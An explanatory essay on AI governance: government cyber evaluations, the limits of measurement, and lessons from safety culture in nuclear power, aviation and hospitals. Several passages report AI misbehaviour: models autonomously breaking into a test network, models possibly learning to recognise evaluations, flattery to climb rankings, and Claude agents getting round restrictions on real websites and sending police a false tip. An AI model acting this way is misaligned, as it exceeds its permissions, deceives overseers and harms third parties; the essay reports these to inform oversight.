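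Bucknall, who also worked on the 2024 paper, used figures from a Stanford index to show what developers tell the public. On average, developers scored 89% for disclosing what their models can do, 47% for risks, 31% for steps to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects on people and society. He thinks they may score badly on effects partly because they have no good way of measuring them. Engineers are unlikely to find one alone, since the effects of a chatbot on schoolchildren or benefit claimants show up in schools and benefit offices.

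Reuel and colleagues also argue that governments need their own technical staff to set priorities, turn them into precise requirements and catch violations. In one of their examples, the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers at the American aviation regulator did not fully understand the new flight software, which escaped closer scrutiny because it was mistakenly classified as low-risk. Boeing's suppression of safety work was a failure of culture, but a company can more easily hide a fault from a regulator whose staff do not understand the engineering.

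### Four cases from outside AI

Steinhardt's essay makes a broader argument for technical work, recommending technology that changes what regulators can see and how much good behaviour costs. He says safety researchers inside AI companies work under leaders who answer to commercial pressure, while engineers who move into politics give up their main advantage in a field full of experienced people. He argues that political will is not the only bottleneck, because voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but governments lack measurements, cheap evaluation tools and well-specified policies. Steinhardt has a stake in this conclusion because he works at Transluce, which builds such tools. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with him in the newsletter Import AI, adding that people then have to work out how to "wire that measurement into governance".

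Steinhardt supports the argument with cases from climate policy and food safety. In each case, it matters who wanted the technology and who made people act on it.

Methane is invisible, but it absorbs infrared light, so a satellite can detect a plume and trace it to a particular site. Scientists, space agencies and campaigners wanted these images, while the companies that owned the leaking wells had little reason to ask for them. Steinhardt says that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. Publicity and the value of the lost gas may each explain part of that. The EU, one of the world's largest gas importers, added legal force by extending its 2024 methane regulation to imported fuel. Steinhardt credits the satellites with making this possible, and his argument is persuasive here because a European official has no right to inspect a well in Texas.

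Fuel economy began with a political demand. After the oil embargo of 1973, the US Congress wanted the country to burn less imported oil. The Environmental Protection Agency was already testing exhaust fumes on chassis dynamometers, which are rollers that turn under a car's wheels and imitate the resistance of a road. Every car could drive the same simulated journey, and the agency could work out the fuel used from the carbon in the exhaust. In 1975 Congress passed a law that set an average for each manufacturer's fleet and fined those that fell short. For a company that sells $n_i$ cars of model $i$, each of which travels $m_i$ miles on a gallon, the average is

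$$\text{fleet average} = \frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i / m_i}.$$

A company that sells equal numbers of 20-mpg and 40-mpg cars averages 26.7 mpg rather than 30, because the 20-mpg car burns twice as much fuel over the same distance. Nobody could enforce such a formula without a repeatable way to measure each car's fuel economy, $m_i$.

When people fall ill from contaminated food, laboratories can sequence the DNA of the bacteria that infected them. If patients in distant towns carry almost identical bacteria, they probably ate the same product, and investigators can look for the factory. American health officials built a national network for comparing bacterial DNA after a 1993 outbreak in which undercooked hamburgers infected hundreds of people and killed four children. They used an older form of DNA fingerprinting before moving to sequencing. But a match did not oblige a company to withdraw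 its product. Until Congress let it order recalls in 2011, the Food and Drug Administration could only ask for them for most foods.

Pasteurisation kills bacteria in milk by heating it, but many poor families in nineteenth-century cities could not afford pasteurised milk. In the 1890s, the philanthropist Nathan Straus opened depots in New York that sold it below cost. According to Steinhardt, subsidised depots like these proved there was a market, commercial investment then brought the price down, and compulsory standards greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks. Doctors and reformers campaigned to make pasteurisation compulsory, many dairies resisted, and city governments made the decision. Chicago passed an early law in 1908.

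Technology made all four of these rules workable, and a legislature, a city or a large customer made them binding. The cases therefore support Steinhardt's claim that a lack of will is not the only bottleneck. They give less support to his stronger claim that the bottlenecks are often "fundamentally technical", which would need cases where governments were ready to act and lacked only an instrument. Methane comes closest to such a case. All four cases are also successes. By contrast, scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii continuously since 1958, and Steinhardt rightly calls that record a foundation of climate policy, but emissions kept rising for decades.

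### A network with no planted way in

A test that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026 is a good example of what only specialists can find out. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tests whether a model can break through the defences of a company network when nobody has left a way in. AISI's earlier simulated networks each contained a deliberate weakness. A model that finds such a weakness may only be good at puzzles, since somebody designed the route for it to find.

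The new network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the network over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break through it without human help. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off because the institute wanted to measure what the models could do, and a refusal to attack reveals little about a model's ability.

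GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record does not prove that it always succeeds. If its true success rate were $p$, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs would be $p^{12}$, which is below 5% when $p$ is less than about 0.78. So it probably succeeds at least three times in four under these conditions.

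The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords but began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most real ones. The institute therefore showed that the models can take over a well-defended network from a foothold inside it, but not that they can get that foothold from outside or escape the notice of a human defender. It plans to test attacks from inside and outside the network separately.

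Others could have done very little of this. The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the public did not yet have, and a journalist or university laboratory trying the released version would mostly have measured OpenAI's safeguards. The institute also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its networks before. An observer without security training would have struggled to tell that kind of research from a textbook attack. OpenAI had already given the model its highest risk rating for hacking and could have run a similar test, but the public would then have had to rely on the company's own account of the results.

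The test also complicates Steinhardt's hope that oversight will become cheap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. Steinhardt expects the cost to follow Wright's law, under which a product becomes cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If the cost fell by 20% per doubling, ten doublings would cut it by almost nine-tenths. But a run on Zero Energy is already cheap. The expensive part is building a network hard enough to be informative, and evaluators have to keep doing this as models improve. Two models got through this network the first time the institute used it.

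### Who decides what to measure

A test cannot settle which harms matter. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but OpenAI wrote the definition of that rating. It counts a model as Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had to decide where to set that threshold and what to do once a model crossed it. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gave only approved security users a version that refuses less. Another company, or a government, could have seen the same results and kept the model off the market.

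Some of these choices are unavoidable for mathematical reasons. Reuel and colleagues pointed out that the AI Act tells developers to reduce bias in their data, although researchers have no agreed definition of fairness. Suppose a tax office uses a model to flag benefit claims for checking. In a given group of claimants, let $p$ be the share of claims that contain errors and $v$ the share of flagged claims that do. Let $m$ be the share of faulty claims the model misses. Then the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags is

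$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot (1-m).$$

As the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out in 2017, a model that makes mistakes therefore cannot have the same $v$, $m$ and $f$ for two groups whose claims contain errors at different rates. Suppose that in both groups half the flagged claims contain errors ($v = 0.5$) and the model misses a fifth of the faulty claims ($m = 0.2$), so that it seems to treat both groups alike. If 10% of claims contain errors in one group and 20% in the other, the model flags about 9% of correct claims ($f$) in the first group and 20% in the second. Honest families in the second group are then more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

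An engineer can prove that these kinds of equality conflict but has no special authority to say which should give way. The parents in the Dutch benefits scandal had at least as good a claim to be heard on that question as the people who built the model.

Supporters of technical governance can accept all of this. Reuel and colleagues say that governing AI involves value-laden decisions, and they reject the idea that technology alone can solve its harms. Bucknall thinks policymakers have to tell engineers what they want, then reconsider once they see what each technical option would do. His example is the threshold for computing power. Engineers can propose several ways of counting the operations that go into a model, and each brings a different number of models under the law. Politicians may then realise that they wanted to cover only a handful, and ask the engineers for a higher threshold.

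The exchange also limits what politicians can reasonably promise. A minister usually cannot guarantee that a model will be fair in all three senses, and someone who understands the mathematics has to tell her so before such a promise becomes law.

### Testing with the company's permission

Specialists may also depend too much on the companies they are supposed to check. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the people who measure AI work under the same competitive pressures and incentives as the people who build it. As developers learn what evaluators look for, their models get better at passing tests but may behave quite differently in use.

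Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The laboratory equipment had worked correctly. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A language model might learn to recognise an evaluation without anyone at the company that built it intending this, which would make the deception harder to prove.

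The British institute has no power to demand access to a model, so it could run the December test only because OpenAI cooperated. Nothing in its report suggests that it went easy on the company. But the finding agreed with a rating OpenAI had already given itself, and a finding the company disputed would be better evidence of the institute's independence. Reuel and colleagues saw a similar weakness in technical standards, which many AI laws rely on for their detail. Standards bodies draw heavily on staff from companies in the industry they write standards for, and those companies save money if the requirements are light.

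One remedy is a legal right of access, which the EU's AI Office already has. Another is for governments to collect evidence that companies do not control, as food inspectors do when they take bacteria from patients and products from shops. For AI, that could mean records of incidents and studies of people who use the models. Steinhardt suggests secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip where an auditor could test a model without being able to copy it. This would address companies' complaint that inspection exposes their secrets, but the technology is not yet mature enough.

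All of these remedies need engineers who do not work for the company under inspection. A regulator with no technical staff would depend on the company completely. The risk of depending on specialists is therefore a better argument for training and paying more independent ones than for relying on specialists less.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

The last objection is that a measurement is useless unless an institution is willing to act on it, and the officials behind Robodebt were unwilling. American fuel economy rules are an even clearer example. Dynamometers still measure fuel consumption as accurately as before, but in July 2025 Congress cut the fine to zero for manufacturers whose fleets miss the standard.

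The response to the December test was mostly advice. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it also advised technical staff to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The centre does not penalise companies that ignore this advice.

Steinhardt replies that measurements can change behaviour before any regulator steps in. AI companies compete for the top places on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and advertise their positions. He thinks a respected ranking for honesty could have a similar effect. It might, but a ranking can also encourage bad behaviour. Chatbot Arena users vote for whichever of two answers they prefer, so a company can climb the ranking by training its model to flatter them, which is one of the faults Steinhardt wants to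 measure.

His argument about timing is a better reply. He expects AI to cause some disruption that makes governments suddenly willing to act, and asks whether the technical foundations will be ready when it does. Congress could restore the fuel-economy fine in one vote because the test and the laboratories still exist. But if a government decided after a serious cyberattack to keep the most dangerous models off the market, it would have to identify them, and the British institute needed five months to build a single network for doing that.

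## Does changing an organisation's culture reduce accidents?

Even a good test depends on people to report its result and managers to act on it. Several dangerous industries have tried to strengthen those habits, and their records are the best evidence on whether changing an organisation's culture reduces accidents.

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. The term spread without an agreed definition, so the group returned to it five years later. *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues at a nuclear plant the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority. The group expected all readers to say they already did this, so it added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. It also warned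 that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

Chernobyl is a less clear example than it first seemed. The 1986 report relied heavily on a Soviet account that blamed the operators. In 1992 the same group revised its findings and gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design, which nobody had properly explained to the operators. It still found a poor safety culture, but now among designers and regulators too. Meanwhile, engineers made the other reactors of that type safer by modifying their control rods and fuel, an improvement that did not depend on the operators' attitudes.

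### How to measure a culture

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, divided culture into three levels. The first is visible signs, such as who gets promoted. The second is stated values, which appear in policies and speeches. The deepest is shared assumptions, which people take for granted and rarely put into words. Questionnaires measure stated values fairly well and assumptions badly, but most studies of safety culture use them.

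Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) offers nuclear companies a survey of 60 statements on subjects such as openness, blame and reporting. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026) gives average scores from 3,480 workers in 15 organisations. Sensitivity to weak signals of danger scored highest, at 4.53. Confidence in the reporting system, which includes whether management will act on a report, was among the lowest, at 3.64. Line managers scored 4.42 for consistency, compared with 3.79 for senior leaders. ONR advises companies to follow up low scores with interviews, group discussions and observation of people at work, because the scores alone don't show what caused them.

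A survey can also miss employees who are afraid to speak up. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes surveys at the safety office of America's aviation regulator. Only 30% of staff replied in 2022 and 37% in 2023. Officials concluded from the second survey that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution, but those who did fear it might well have ignored the survey. The American nuclear regulator gets replies from 70% or more of its staff. A survey with poor questions may reveal little even if everyone replies. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that one safety culture scale could not distinguish between groups at a plant, although researchers expected those groups to differ.

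### Nuclear plants

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO is a private inspectorate. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn each other's at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. The companies also had a strong common motive, because another serious accident at any plant might have closed them all.

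Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the problems extended to the company's top management, and its senior executives left.

American plants did become safer and more reliable, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the companies' culture, INPO, a strong independent regulator and rules that concentrate on the largest risks, all of which were present during the same years. Plants also redesigned their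 control rooms after Three Mile Island and trained operators on better simulators.

Comparing plants with each other avoids part of this problem. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a survey from the summer of 2010 in which 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation, rated their plant's safety culture. The researchers correlated each site's average score with 11 measures of performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, for 2010 and again for 2011. A correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1. Here a negative correlation supports the culture claim, because it means that plants with higher scores had fewer problems.

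Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. Those 13 ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the survey scores account for roughly 7% to 20% of the differences between plants on those measures. The correlation with unplanned shutdowns was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. With only 63 sites, the true correlation for 2010 could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.13 and −0.57.

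Even the firmer correlations do not show that culture was the cause. A year of breakdowns could lower workers' opinion of their managers, which would produce the same pattern. Several of the measures count inspectors' findings about human performance or the handling of problems, so those correlations partly compare the staff's view of a plant with an inspector's. The quality of training had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010 ($r$ = −0.46), but this had almost disappeared by 2011 (−0.09). Workers agreed most strongly with statements about their own responsibility for safety, and those answers were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and INPO, say that their design cannot establish a cause.

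They also summarise earlier research in other industries. Three reviews of many studies found correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 between safety culture and fewer accidents or injuries. The correlations with safe behaviour were higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, probably partly because workers reported on both their employer and their own behaviour. In one study that followed people for five years, a better safety climate (how people currently see their employer's commitment to safety) led to more motivation and then safer behaviour, which led to fewer accidents a year later. But climate did not itself predict the next year's accidents. If culture prevents accidents, it seems to do so through several steps, losing some of its effect at each one.

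### Juniors and captains

The aviation industry tried to change one habit, the reluctance of junior crew to contradict a captain. In 1977 a KLM captain in Tenerife began his take-off without clearance while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was off the runway, but the captain dismissed the question. The planes collided, killing 583 people. The next year a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The others mentioned the fuel but did not press him hard enough, and the plane ran out.

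In 1981, after a NASA workshop on such accidents, United Airlines began teaching what became known as crew resource management. Junior crew members learn to state a concern, then repeat it more directly if the captain ignores it. Captains learn to ask for objections. Crews practise together in a simulator and discuss their performance afterwards.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews usually liked it, and many studies found better attitudes or teamwork in the simulator, but the reviewers could not establish whether it prevented accidents. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined the results of 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but too little evidence to judge its effect on accidents.

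Crashes are so rare that an airline could go a decade without one whether or not it trained its crews. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) reports no fatal accidents in European commercial aviation since 2016. Flying also became safer for technical reasons while the training spread, as aircraft gained alarms that warn of approaching ground and systems that tell the pilots of converging aircraft how to avoid each other. The training probably helped, since it addresses a failure that investigators heard on cockpit recordings, but nobody can say how many of the lives saved since 1981 were saved by it.

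### Surgery with a checklist

Hospitals provide better tests because complications and deaths are common enough to count. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Toronto and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team stops to go through the checklist before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Its members introduce themselves, confirm the patient and the operation, and say what might go wrong. The checklist combines technical checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics, with steps that give nurses a reason to speak to surgeons.

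Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist or expressed interest in it. But the researchers compared each hospital in the study only with its own earlier results, so the measured effect would include anything else that improved over the year. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

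A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Nearly all adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted a checklist with 106,370 afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

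The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The odds of death after its introduction were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so they could have fallen by as much as a fifth. If the measured fall was real, there were about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the interval rules out a fall close to the pilot's, where the odds nearly halved. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since most went home the same day and a fifth had eye operations. That does not fully explain the difference, because deaths among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

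One explanation is that hospital staff filled in the checklist without having the conversations it was meant to prompt. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands. Most of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, thought such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Two of the pilot's researchers also objected to the Ontario study's methods. Its follow-up period began three months after each hospital introduced the checklist and lasted three months, which may have been too soon for a new habit to form.

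Urbach and colleagues noted that the studies with results as good as the pilot's had all included team training or a wider safety system. This fits the explanation, but other evidence does not. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or other special effort alongside the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery halved there, but the overall death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after. It is hard to tell from the label "training" how well the training was done.

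Most of this research did not use random assignment. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies, all before-and-after comparisons or studies that followed groups of patients. Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a stronger test in 2015. Five surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist one after another in random order, so the departments still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance. The checklist can evidently work where people use it well, but Ontario's experience suggests that a government cannot count on the same benefit from requiring it.

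### Training the whole team

The US Department of Veterans Affairs tried something closer to a change of culture. Its hospitals closed their operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together in methods adapted from aviation. They learned to challenge each other, and to hold a briefing before each operation and a discussion after it. Trainers then coached them for a year. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported the results for 108 hospitals, of which 74 had been through the programme and 34 had not.

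Deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others. The simplest estimate of the programme's effect subtracts one change from the other:

$$(14 - 17) - (14 - 15) = -2.$$

That is two fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. The subtraction removes any improvement that both groups shared, such as better anaesthetics, but not the effect of their different starting points. The trained hospitals began with a worse record and finished level, and a hospital tends to improve after an unusually bad year even without help. Neily and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences between the hospitals and still found a decline about 50% greater in the trained group. Deaths also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme. This is good evidence that team training saves lives, though random assignment would have made it stronger.

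### Infections in Michigan and England

In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues set out to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that intensive care staff put into large veins. Staff at 103 units washed their hands, covered the patient with a sterile sheet, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, avoided veins in the groin where possible and removed lines that patients no longer needed. The programme also found a local leader for each unit, told staff their infection rates every month and gave nurses authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of central line use to 1.4 within 18 months.

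England copied the programme in 2009 under the name Matching Michigan. The infection rate in adult units fell by about 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48, but much of that improvement probably came from a wider effort, as hospitals had been under pressure to reduce infections for years. English units joined in groups at different times, so Julian Bion and colleagues could check what happened before each group's training. Infections were already falling in units that had not started, and they did not fall faster after the training. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care also fell, though the programme could hardly have prevented those.

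Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed some of the English units and found that many staff saw the programme as a government scheme imposed from above. Some believed they already did what it asked, a reaction the IAEA's advisers had predicted among nuclear managers. Michigan's hospitals, by contrast, had volunteered, and their own professional network led the work. English units also started with lower infection rates, so the programme had less room to reduce them.

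Michigan's result could have been partly due to a background trend, because the study had no comparison group. Jill Marsteller and colleagues partly resolved this doubt with a trial that randomly assigned 45 American intensive care units to start the same programme either at once or later. By the end of 2007, the rate had fallen from 4.48 to 1.33 in the units that started at once, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in those still waiting. The waiting units also improved once they started the programme.

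None of these trials separated the effect of culture from that of chlorhexidine, a disinfectant that kills bacteria whatever the hospital's culture. But the disinfectant can't work if a hurried doctor skips it and nobody dares to say so. The hospital evidence therefore supports the weak culture claim, that technical measures work better where people feel able to insist on them. It does not support reforming an organisation's culture first and adding technical measures later. In the programmes that worked, staff changed their habits around a specific task and could see the result in a number they trusted.

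### Whose culture?

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, doubts that managers can install a culture. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) distinguishes three ideas of safety culture. Some researchers treat it as a set of attitudes that cause safe behaviour, and others as something that managers can build through good organisational design. Silbey prefers to see culture as the meanings and practices that people continually produce by working together. On this view, culture is the setting in which everything else happens, so nobody can change it and expect a predictable result.

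Her other objection is that talk of culture overlooks power. It suggests that everyone in a company shares the same aims, when owners, managers and workers often want different things. It also tends to put responsibility on the people with the least authority. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, an American industry spokesman pointed to differences in "safety culture" between countries. Eight months later, the company had a similar accident at its plant in West Virginia.

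Silbey's main example is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion in 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had judged safety largely by its rate of injuries to individual workers, which was improving. An independent panel found that this had given the company false confidence about the design and maintenance of the plant. BP named tired workers as one of the causes, but they were tired because managers relied on routine overtime instead of hiring. The panel's report used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, though Silbey credits the panel with putting responsibility on the company's board. The American nuclear data fit this criticism of injury figures, since injury rates in 2010 had no relation to workers' views of their plant's safety culture.

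Silbey's first objection goes too far if it means that nobody can deliberately improve how people work together, since the veterans' hospitals seem to have done so. But it is a fair warning against relying on posters and speeches about values, and it helps to explain why a practice that worked among volunteers achieved less when a government ordered everyone to adopt it. Her point about power is also consistent with INPO's history. INPO could affect a company's premiums and embarrass its chief executive in front of his peers, but at Peach Bottom that was not enough until a regulator closed the plant. Silbey thinks that regulators, unions, courts and insurers, each with its own reasons to press for safety, are more dependable than a company in which everyone is supposed to agree. The NRC has been reluctant to use its powers on culture directly. Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety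 Culture* that the agency's 2011 policy statement urged plant owners to have a good safety culture but did not require one.

### Inside AI companies

David Manheim, a researcher on risk and policy, gives several reasons why AI companies would find it harder than airlines or hospitals to build such a culture. Their staff do not agree on what the main dangers are. Many of the harms are rare, lie in the future or affect other people, whereas a pilot who makes a mistake may die. Other industries reinforce good habits through routines such as checklists and drills, but these address known, recurring dangers. AI developers also inherited habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work and openness is the norm, and from start-ups that prize speed. Manheim suggests that companies search for future risks systematically, pay people to attack their systems and submit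 to audits, although he expects audits to become box-ticking where managers do not care about the result.

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, gave a similar account of the company when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". One departing employee's opinion is weak evidence about a whole company. But no AI developer publishes surveys like the nuclear industry's, so outsiders have to rely on such statements and on incidents.

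In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said that communicating with METR was part of his job. All three feared that the way OpenAI explained the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

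Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and safety researchers can break them. But if other employees conclude that talking to an evaluator is dangerous, they may keep quiet even if the company's account is accurate. Workers at a nuclear plant can take a concern outside the company to the NRC, and federal law forbids their employer to punish them for it. In 2010 the NRC received an average of six such reports about each site in the study by Morrow and colleagues, and 66 about one of the sites.

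Anthropic's behaviour in the same month is easier to assess because it published an account of its own failure. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company's Claude models did things on real websites that nobody had asked for, usually by getting round a restriction when they should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

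Publishing the failures and stopping the tests are what a good safety culture should produce. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report that one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police in July. The police called that delay "unacceptable", according to *The Business Times*. Willingness to admit a mistake was of little use during those two months, when the company needed monitoring that would have caught the false tip sooner. Such incidents also weaken one of Manheim's reasons for pessimism, because AI developers now have actual failures to learn from. A company could count them per thousand hours of an AI agent's work, as hospitals count infections per thousand days of catheter use.

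INPO is an obvious model for sharing such lessons between companies. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies can help make advanced AI safer by using the companies' own expertise. Its advice is partly for the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers set up in 2023. But INPO's members all depended on one insurer and one regulator, and they expected an accident at one company to harm them all. AI companies have no common insurer that can insist on inspections, and a developer might hope to win customers from a rival whose model had caused harm. Without these pressures, a voluntary body will probably have the most influence on companies that already take safety seriously.

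Legal protection for employees who report danger depends less on a company's goodwill. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish staff who work on the gravest risks for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The law does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who speaks to one must rely on other laws or her employer's rules. In the EU, general whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

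The California law also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report danger internally. The company must give whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. ONR advises nuclear companies to give similar feedback to everyone who submits a safety report.

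## Can people without technical training improve decisions about a technology?

Employees who report danger usually understand the technology, but farmers, patients and people who live near a laboratory often don't. There are three separate arguments for giving them a part in decisions. They may know facts that the experts lack. They may judge what matters at least as well as the experts do. They may also bear the risk, which gives them a claim to consent to it or refuse it.

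People without technical training can contribute factual claims, value judgements and consent, and each needs different evidence. Anyone can check their factual claims, which may turn out to be wrong. Measurement can refute the factual assumptions behind a value judgement, but not the judgement itself. People do not have to be right to give or refuse consent, but their consent means little if they had no power to say no.

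### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto British hills. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned moving or slaughtering sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Scotland followed within days, and the restrictions soon covered about 9,000 British farms and more than 4 million sheep. The last restrictions ended 26 years later (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

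The three weeks came from a reasonable calculation with a false assumption. A lamb gets rid of half the caesium in its body about every 12 days. If its meat starts at $C_0$ becquerels per kilogram, the level after $t$ days is roughly

$$C(t) = C_\infty + (C_0 - C_\infty)\,2^{-t/12},$$

where $C_\infty$ is the level at which the caesium it eats balances the caesium it excretes. Early samples of Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels, against a limit of 1,000. On clean grass $C_\infty$ is zero, and the level falls to about 450 in three weeks. The ministry expected the new grass to be clean because research on lowland clay had shown that soil locks caesium away. Hill soils are acidic and full of organic matter, which left the caesium free to enter the grass year after year. If that kept $C_\infty$ at 1,200, for example, a lamb on the hill would never fall below the limit. In July the government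 made the ban indefinite.

The farmers knew about sheep, pasture and markets. They did not correct the scientists' soil chemistry, although people sometimes tell the story that way. Hill lambs normally come down to better grass for three weeks of fattening and then go straight to slaughter, and a hill farm has too little of that grass to keep them longer. The farmer picks the day of sale by judging prices, disease, the condition of the lambs and his own need for cash. Waiting, as officials told him to, meant delaying his only large income of the year and using up grass that his breeding ewes needed. By mid-August overgrazing was bad enough that the government let farmers sell contaminated sheep if inspectors had marked them with paint, though nobody could slaughter a marked animal until it passed a later test.

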